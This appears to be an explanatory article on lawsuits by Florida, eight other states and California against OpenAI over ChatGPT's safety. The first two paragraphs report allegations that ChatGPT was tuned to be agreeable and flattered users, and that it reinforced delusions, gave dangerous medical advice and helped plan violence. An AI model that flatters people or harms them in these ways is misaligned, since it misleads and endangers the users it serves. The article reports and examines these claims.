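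PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* notes that the complaint also uses the GPT-4o episode, and cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, because yes is often the right answer. OpenAI's account of the update is much more useful to the state.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, Scripps News reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over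 ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). California's November suit focuses on OpenAI's safety claims and the dangers its models pose to the public.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls, in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may predate that version. But it also reports that Common Sense Media had found that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended.

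OpenAI will find it harder than Meta to rely on Section 230 in these cases, because its own software, not another user, wrote the words. Companies can still argue that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at an early stage of a case against Character.ai over a teenager's suicide. Proving what caused a death or a delusion remains difficult, but the plaintiffs can show a jury exactly what the chatbot wrote.
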